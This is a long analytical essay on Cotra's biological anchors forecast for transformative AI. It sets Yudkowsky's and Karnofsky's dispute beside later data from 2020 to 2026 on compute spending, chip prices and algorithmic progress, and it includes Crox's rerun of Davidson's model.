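Carl Shulman, who has written about the evolution anchor, still thinks compute deserves the most attention. Over the history of AI, compute has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers has grown by only a few. More compute also lets researchers run more experiments and makes new methods worth trying. If researchers usually find good ideas soon after the hardware that makes them useful becomes available, compute can be used to predict dates even though progress also requires ideas. That pattern is plausible for the ideas researchers have found, but we have no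 comparable list of ideas that hardware has made possible and nobody has found yet.

### A millionfold saving

Suppose the training requirement with 2020 algorithms is exactly 1e35 FLOP, about the median of the rough mixture, and a future design idea reduces it by six orders of magnitude, on top of ordinary algorithmic progress. The idea alone lowers the requirement to 1e29 FLOP.

In Cotra's model, a millionfold reduction in compute would have to come from algorithmic progress. That is about 20 halvings, which would take 40 to 60 years at one halving every two to three years. The model also caps the total reduction, and for the lifetime anchor the cap is about two orders of magnitude, so the reduction never reaches a factor of a million. Cotra mentions "breakthrough" progress that could make an impossible training run feasible, but her smooth halving rate doesn't predict when such a breakthrough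 would happen.

On the rough projections for prices, spending and algorithms, effective compute reaches 1e29 FLOP in about 2030 and 1e35 in about 2049. If Y is the year when somebody has the idea, the compute becomes affordable in

*the earlier of 2049 and (the later of 2030 and Y).*

| Year of the idea | Year the compute becomes affordable | What decides the date |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2030 | Effective compute |
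| 2035 | 2035 | The idea |
| 2045 | 2045 | The idea |
| After 2049, or never | 2049 | Effective compute |

Over a span of almost two decades, transformative AI arrives in whatever year someone has the idea. Yudkowsky expects something like this, though he doesn't say how much compute the idea would save. He thinks that if AGI takes until 2040, developers will probably reach it by a method nobody knew in 2021, because they look for the cheapest and fastest route. A small improvement to existing networks could be enough, provided it saved much more compute than the model allows.

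Cotra's framework could include such an event if forecasters gave it a probability for each year. With a 2% chance per year from 2026, the idea would have a 37% chance of arriving by the end of 2048, and the median date would stay at 2049. With a 5% chance per year, the median would move to 2039. But nobody has a good way to choose between 2% and 5%, or to show that the saving would be a millionfold rather than tenfold.

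### Which way would new insights move the date?

Yudkowsky calls the anchors uninformative, yet he also thinks Cotra's dates are too late. In the dialogue, his imagined Open Philanthropy asks how he can hold both views. He concedes that the objection has some force, but replies that the biological estimate provides very little information about dates. He expects AGI sooner because of his own view of AI, which doesn't depend on that estimate. He declines to name a median year, but says his behaviour implies one well before 2050.

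He expects earlier dates because knowledge generally accumulates. For readers who insist on using biology, he describes a scale with evolution's computation at one end and a single brain's at the other. Gradient descent has already brought the requirement about ten orders of magnitude below evolution's, and he expects further discoveries to bring it closer to one brain's.

The true compute requirement and a forecaster's estimate of it can move in different directions. New knowledge can only lower the requirement, because developers can keep using the old method if a new one is worse. Moravec's estimate was too low, but that is compatible with a falling requirement, because an estimate can rise when people discover that a problem is harder than they thought. Yudkowsky's point about accumulating knowledge is therefore a reason to expect the requirement to fall from its current level, but it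 doesn't show that Cotra's starting estimate is too high.

Karnofsky accepts that a very different approach might appear before transformative AI does, but he objects to confidence that one will dominate by 2040. Deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs of the previous decade, and neural networks have been a leading approach for much of the history of AI. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree about the size and timing of future insights. It would be evidence for Yudkowsky's view if a new design greatly reduced the compute needed, and for Karnofsky's if gains stayed small and steady for a long time. Experiments can also help to show whether existing networks can be scaled far enough.

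They would still disagree about method even if they agreed on all of that. Karnofsky thinks a rough calculation with known faults can still rule out some extreme views about dates. Yudkowsky thinks a number from the wrong calculation distorts people's judgement, however many caveats come with it, and that people should plan for no more than about two years' warning. Nostalgebraist's complaint about complicated models whose results depend on a few inputs is also about method. The future price of chips, by contrast, is an empirical question that has little to do with brains or insights.

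## What the record from 2020 to 2026 shows

By 2026, forecasters could check Cotra's predictions about chip prices, training budgets and algorithms against several years of data. Nobody has built transformative AI, so the data are useful for judging her forecast of effective compute growth, but much less so for judging her estimate of the training requirement. Alexander made the comparison in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He used John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model, for which Crox had replaced the model's growth rates with newer measurements from Epoch AI.

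On Alexander's figures, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, and it grew 10.7 times a year:

| | Expected growth per year | Measured growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The 2.8 is the expected total divided by the expected algorithmic gain. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall. Crox's figures are further apart, at 2.5 times a year for the original interactive version of Davidson's model and about 12 times a year for the actual record. He and Alexander both assume algorithms improved threefold a year, but Crox uses a higher growth rate for physical compute.

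### Spending, chip prices and longer training runs

Cotra's forecast for the size of the largest training run was very close. She expected a developer to spend $1 billion on a single run in 2025, and her price trend implied that a dollar would then buy about 4e17 FLOP, for a total of 4e26 FLOP. Published estimates for the largest runs of 2025 reach about 5e26. Her forecast was bold, because GPT-3's training cost only about $3 million at her 2020 price. One reader of the retrospective had assumed that she didn't understand how reluctant lenders would be to finance data centres on this scale, but conceded that she had been right.

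Two of Cotra's errors offset each other. Computation was much cheaper than she had assumed, as she acknowledged in 2022, but developers also spent less than she expected on single training runs, under $1 billion each. Epoch AI estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, so even a very large run took only a small share of its compute budget.

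Cotra also expected growth to slow after 2025, with spending doubling every two years, or growing by a factor of 1.4 a year. Crox reports Epoch AI measurements that show spending growing by a factor of 2.6 a year. Computation per dollar improved by 35% to 60% a year, compared with 32% in Cotra's model.

Neither Cotra nor Davidson included the length of training runs. A company that trains on the same chips for six months instead of three gets twice as much computation. If spending grows 2.6 times a year and compute per dollar rises 35% a year, physical compute grows about 3.5 times a year, but Epoch AI's headline figure was 4.6 times. Longer runs may explain part of the difference, though Crox notes that the price trend depends on which years one measures.

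### Why the algorithmic estimate was too low

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They took six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019, trained each until it matched the accuracy a model called AlexNet reached in 2012, and counted the FLOP. The compute needed halved about every 16 months. She also had a figure for commercial optimisation software, whose running time on a standard set of problems and fixed hardware halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. Christiano told her that an older survey of six fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

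She then lengthened the halving time to between two and three years for most anchors. Her reasons were that:

- Image classification and optimisation are narrow problems with clear benchmarks, so large groups of researchers can work directly on improving the score.
- Nobody had trained a transformative model, so researchers could make one cheaper only indirectly, by improving methods on other tasks and hoping that the gains carried over.
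- A transformative model might need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and movement, before its total cost halved.

She expected many readers to change this adjustment, and some to make it in the opposite direction.

Cotra's adjustment explains less of the error than the study's estimate does. A 16-month halving time means algorithms become 1.7 times as efficient each year. Using that figure unchanged would have closed a little under a third of the gap between 1.3 and 3.0 on a logarithmic scale.

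Alexander attributes the rest to the choice of task. Later research found that measured progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. Researchers had already made the simplest improvements on the easy task of matching AlexNet, but many such improvements remained for the most advanced AI.

This is probably only part of the explanation, because researchers have also measured faster progress in image recognition itself. Epoch AI cites a 2022 estimate by Erdil and Besiroglu that vision algorithms improved 2.5 times a year (0.4 orders of magnitude). The low end of their 80% range is about 1.8 times a year, slightly above the rate Hernandez and Brown found. Cotra's estimate could therefore have been too low even if language had progressed no faster than vision.

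The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* put past growth in effective compute at about one order of magnitude a year over a decade. This was not a sudden acceleration. The forecasts were too low largely because they assumed that this growth would slow.

### Three times a year, or sixty?

Estimates of current algorithmic progress range from about 3x to about 60x a year, mostly because people measure different things.

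Epoch AI's figure of about 3 comes from comparing language models released in different years to estimate how much less compute a newer one needs for the same performance. Crox points out that the estimate uses few data points, combines different tests, and can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data. A later estimate, which compares families of models built with different algorithms, is about 3.5.

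The highest figures measure how quickly the compute needed to match a recent leading model falls after somebody has built it. Developers who follow can copy published methods or train on text that the leading model wrote, so they may reach the same scores with very little compute. A 60-fold fall in the compute needed to catch up therefore doesn't imply an equal fall in the compute needed to reach a new level first. A forecast of transformative AI depends on the compute needed to get there first, so the lower estimates are the relevant ones.

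The rate also depends on scale. The 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 works out at 2.5 times a year, but Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of at most 1.2 times a year in small models. Cotra's 1.3 would have been about right for small models. Some other improvements, such as finely tuned training settings, may help only one model or family of models. If so, the estimates overstate the gain that carries over to later models.

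| What researchers measured | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| Small language models, without gains that depend on scale | At most 1.2 times |
| Compute to match AlexNet, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7 times |
| Vision models, later estimate | 2.5 times |
| Language models at equal performance | 3 times |
| Families of models with different algorithms | 3.5 times |
| Catching up with a recent leading model | Up to about 60 times |

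None of these is a measurement of the compute needed for transformative AI. Cotra's worry that progress on measurable tasks might not carry over to transformative tasks is still reasonable, even though it led her to lower an estimate that was already too low.

### From orders of magnitude to years

A faster growth rate brings the anchors closer together in time. If two anchors differ by some number of orders of magnitude, the delay between them is

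*years = orders of magnitude / log₁₀(growth in effective compute per year).*

Alexander summarizes the forecasts with a single growth rate of 3.6 times a year. Growth is slower in the earlier rough calculation for 2050, because spending approaches its ceiling. There, effective compute grows 2.1 times a year, from about 1e27 FLOP in 2025 to 2e35 in 2050.

| Gap between medians | Orders of magnitude | At 2.1 times a year | At 3.6 times a year | At 10.7 times a year |
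|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short to medium horizon | 3.5 | 11 years | 6 years | 3 years |
| Short to long horizon | 7 | 21 years | 13 years | 7 years |
| Short horizon to evolution | 10 | 30 years | 18 years | 10 years |
| Human lifetime to evolution | 13 | 40 years | 23 years | 13 years |

In 2020, forecasters who differed by ten orders of magnitude on how much compute transformative AI would need were disagreeing about whether it would arrive within one career or the next. At the measured rate of growth, the same difference puts their forecasts about a decade apart.

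That holds only if the measured rate continues, which most forecasters doubt. Crox thinks physical compute can grow four- to fivefold a year only until around 2030, when a leading company's data centres for training and running models would cost close to $1 trillion. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year from 2026 to 2030 and 2.1-fold a year after that, ten orders of magnitude would again take decades (about 22 years, most of them after 2030).

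Forecasts of fast progress have also been wrong. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* checks the early part of AI Futures Project's own scenario of rapid AI development. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, rose surprisingly slowly compared with the group's forecast of 85% by mid-2025. The group considers what would follow if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace. It also expects growth in training compute and in the number of researchers to slow, which moves its adjusted dates later by about a year.

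### Where the largest training runs stand among the anchors

The largest runs of 2025 used about 5e26 FLOP. To compare them with the anchors, which assume the algorithms of 2020, we have to multiply by five years of algorithmic progress:

| Algorithmic gain per year | Gain from 2020 to 2025 | Effective compute (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times, Cotra's forecast | 4 times | 2e27 |
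| 2.5 times | 98 times | 5e28 |
| 3 times | 243 times | 1e29 |
| 3.5 times | 525 times | 3e29 |
| 60 times, catch-up | 780 million times | 4e35 |

The last row shows why catch-up rates are unsuitable here. It would put 2025 models above the median of Cotra's whole mixture and more than a million times above the estimate based on ordinary progress. Without that row, the central estimate is about 1e29 FLOP, with a plausible range from 2e27 to 3e29. The size of the training run is also uncertain because it is an outside estimate.

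An effective compute of 1e29 is about ten times the lifetime anchor's median and about a hundredth of the short-horizon anchor's median. The next table shows when a leading run would reach each of the higher medians. The last column assumes growth slows to 2.1 times a year from 2030 onward.

| Anchor | Median (FLOP) | Year at 10.7 times a year | Year if growth slows in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, short horizon | 1e31 | 2027 | 2027 |
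| Genome | 3e33 | 2029 | 2029 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3e34 | 2030 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1e38 | 2034 | Early 2040s |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 2037 | About 2050 |

These dates are calculated from the measured growth rate, so any doubt about that rate applies to them too. Limits on electricity, chip production or data could stop the growth earlier.

Nobody has built transformative AI, so no anchor has proved correct, and the lack of success so far does little to distinguish between them. The spread-out version of Cotra's mixture gave only about a 10% chance that 1e29 FLOP would be enough. If developers would certainly have succeeded had 1e29 FLOP been enough, the weight on the lifetime anchor should fall from 5% to about 2%, and the weight on the short horizon from 20% to about 17%, while the medium horizon should rise from 30% to 32%. The actual changes should be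 smaller, because the training requirement allows for years of experiments at the necessary scale, so developers might have had enough compute and still failed.

The result is more informative about the lowest compute requirements. Kokotajlo's 2021 median of 3e29 FLOP is at the top of the range for 2025. The hypothesis that a brain-sized language model is enough has the same figure. If that hypothesis is right, developers should reach transformative AI soon, and each larger training run that fails to produce it will be evidence against the hypothesis.

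Epoch AI's Direct Approach doesn't give a precise test either. It produces an upper bound, so Epoch AI's interactive model reduces the distance between the bound and 1e25 FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, to five-sevenths of its original size. A bound of 1e32 FLOP, for example, becomes an estimate of 1e30. Epoch AI expects the bound to be too high by no more than a few orders of magnitude because it expects language models like today's to remain the main approach, but the size of the reduction is a judgement.

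### How the rerun reached 2030

Alexander reports that Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2030 once Epoch AI's growth rates replace the original ones. He takes this as evidence that faster growth explains most of the error in the earlier forecasts. But Crox changed the training requirement as well as the growth rates:

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
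| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The starting date of 2040 comes from the interactive version of the model, while Davidson's 10,000 simulations had a median of 2043. Crox then built three scenarios with different assumptions about automation and slowing growth. The dates for full automation were 2026, 2027 to 2028, and 2035, and his overall average was 2030.

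Crox based the lower requirement on an estimate of what AI could already do. Crox judged that the systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. In METR's tests of research engineering, the best of these systems had matched people given about four hours. In Davidson's model, automating all tasks takes six orders of magnitude more compute than automating 1% of them. Crox estimated that the late-2024 systems had used an effective 1e27 FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms, so full automation should need about 2e32 FLOP, compared with the 1e36 Davidson had assumed.

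Crox acknowledges that the 2.5% is hard to check and considers anything from 1% to 10% reasonable. The calculation also depends on Davidson's guess about how automation grows with compute. If the later steps towards full automation turn out to be much harder than the first ones, the compute requirement could be orders of magnitude higher. In Crox's conservative scenario, it is 1e35 FLOP.

Still, in his results the requirement mattered at least as much as the growth rate. Correcting the growth rate alone moved the date by five or six years, while lowering the requirement alone moved it by eight. Updating algorithmic progress is therefore not enough to move Davidson's forecast to 2030.

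### One wrong input, or the wrong method?

Alexander thinks Cotra did almost everything right but that a single bad estimate spoiled the result. In his reading of the record, progress came from compute, as she expected, and people could measure better algorithms as a multiple of compute without needing a new theory for each one.

He also argues that the choice of anchors hardly mattered because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, leaving a brain-sized model trained on tasks lasting hours or days near the centre. In the rough version of the mixture, this holds for the median. The medium-horizon median of 3e34 FLOP is only half an order of magnitude below the mixture's, a difference of less than two years even at the slow rate. But the other anchors matter for early dates. At 1e30 FLOP, the medium-horizon anchor alone gives a 7% chance of success, while the mixture gives 14%. Alexander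 concedes that the average may be sensible by luck.

A reply on the forum LessWrong rejects this defence. Multiplying several rough guesses can work well because some of the errors cancel, but only if each guess is roughly right. If each of five guesses is off by a factor of two in a random direction, the product is typically off by a factor of four or five. An irrelevant quantity, such as the computation in nematodes, can be wrong by any amount, and the writer takes its presence in the report as a sign that the other anchors deserve suspicion too.

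The reply compares Cotra's average to an economic forecast of 2.5% growth whose worst case is the Second Coming and whose best case is the arrival of aliens. The 2.5% figure might look sensible, but nobody should trust the economist who produced it. The comparison is unfair to the evolution anchor as a rough ceiling, because we can ask whether that much computation would be enough without assuming that engineers will copy nematodes. It is a better objection to using the anchor's midpoint in an average.

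The two sides also disagree about test-time compute, which is the computation a model uses while working on a problem. Cotra's formula leaves it out, but the reply attributes much of the recent speed-up to reasoning models' use of it. Each earlier generation of GPT models used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much as GPT-4, and probably less. The reply describes this as the kind of change Yudkowsky had warned would make Cotra's calculation useless.

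Alexander counts only two sharp changes in the trends. Training runs began growing faster around 2010, and METR's task time horizons began growing faster around 2024. He associates the second change with test-time compute, but thinks it was too small to explain an error of orders of magnitude, and less radical than the new paradigm he had thought Yudkowsky was predicting.

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that reasoning models were exactly what he had in mind. He said he and Christiano had discussed training models on the outcomes of their reasoning in the 2010s, and that he had left the idea out of his essay to avoid drawing attention to it. Readers can't check the private conversation, but the essay says that even a small change within deep learning would upset the forecast if it cut the compute needed by more than half every two years.

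By that standard, the forecast would have failed even without reasoning models. Halving the compute requirement every two years means a gain of 1.4 times a year, but Epoch AI measured a gain of about 3 times a year. Alexander would say the input was wrong, and Yudkowsky would say nobody could have known the right one. The measurements support both views, because Cotra's framework could have used the right rate, but she had little chance of choosing it from her sources in 2020.

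Test-time compute also fits compute-based forecasting better than the reply suggests, since Davidson had already allowed for it in one version of his forecast. A commenter on the reply argues that the gain is limited because long chains of reasoning soon cost more than hiring a person. On this view, test-time compute gave AI about two years of progress almost free, but it can't replace the many orders of magnitude still available from larger training runs.

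Other commenters suspect that Cotra's inputs mattered less than which dates seemed respectable at the time. One suggests that if she had known the true rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date looked respectable again. Her 2022 revision offers some support for this, because nearly all of her changes pointed to earlier dates and she attributed them largely to further thought and discussion. Alexander doubts this explanation because Cotra had very few studies of algorithmic progress to choose from. The explanation is also hard to test, since a forecaster who honestly learned from colleagues would have moved in the same direction as they did.

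Even a wrong forecast can help people reason about its inputs. One commenter moved from a date around 2050 to one around 2030 by putting different values into Cotra's model. Another described a similar forecasting problem in business, having been asked in 2015 to predict the size of the 2025 market for carbon-fibre car parts. Reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart, so the commenter refused to publish a number and instead drew a flowchart of possible developments. Cotra did publish a number, which people mostly repeated without its range of uncertainty.

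Alexander's broader warning is about how people treated the model's uncertainty. Many critics saw that the model could be wrong and still expected nothing unusual to happen, but its largest known error made its predicted date for transformative AI too late.

### How much less efficient than a brain?

David Schneider-Joseph raised a different problem, which Alexander thought important enough to repeat in *Open Thread 422*. It concerns Cotra's estimate of how far the algorithms of 2020 fell short of the brain, which Schneider-Joseph gives as about two and a half orders of magnitude, plus or minus one. Cotra supported the estimate by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys, solar panels with leaves, and the energy efficiency of a V100 chip with the brain's.

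He objects that the estimate is supposed to describe the methods of 2020, but most of these comparisons have little to do with machine learning in that year. Someone making them in 2000 or 2040 would get much the same answer, even though algorithms would have improved enormously in between. Alexander had not heard the point before and asked whether everyone had missed it.

The objection affects only part of the calculation. Cotra took the relationship between model size and training data from actual networks, and she compared the abilities of bees and mice with those of models that existed in 2020. But the size of the transformative model depends partly on comparisons of the kind Schneider-Joseph criticises, and a tenfold error in that size changes the neural network anchors about 63-fold. The thousandfold factor in the lifetime anchor has a similar weakness, though evidence about how much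 data models need also supports that factor.

The error could go in either direction, since nobody knows which year's algorithms the comparisons describe. The faster algorithms improve, the larger the error. Misdating the estimate by five years changes the compute requirement by a factor of about four at Cotra's rate of 1.3 times a year, and by a factor of 243 at three times a year.
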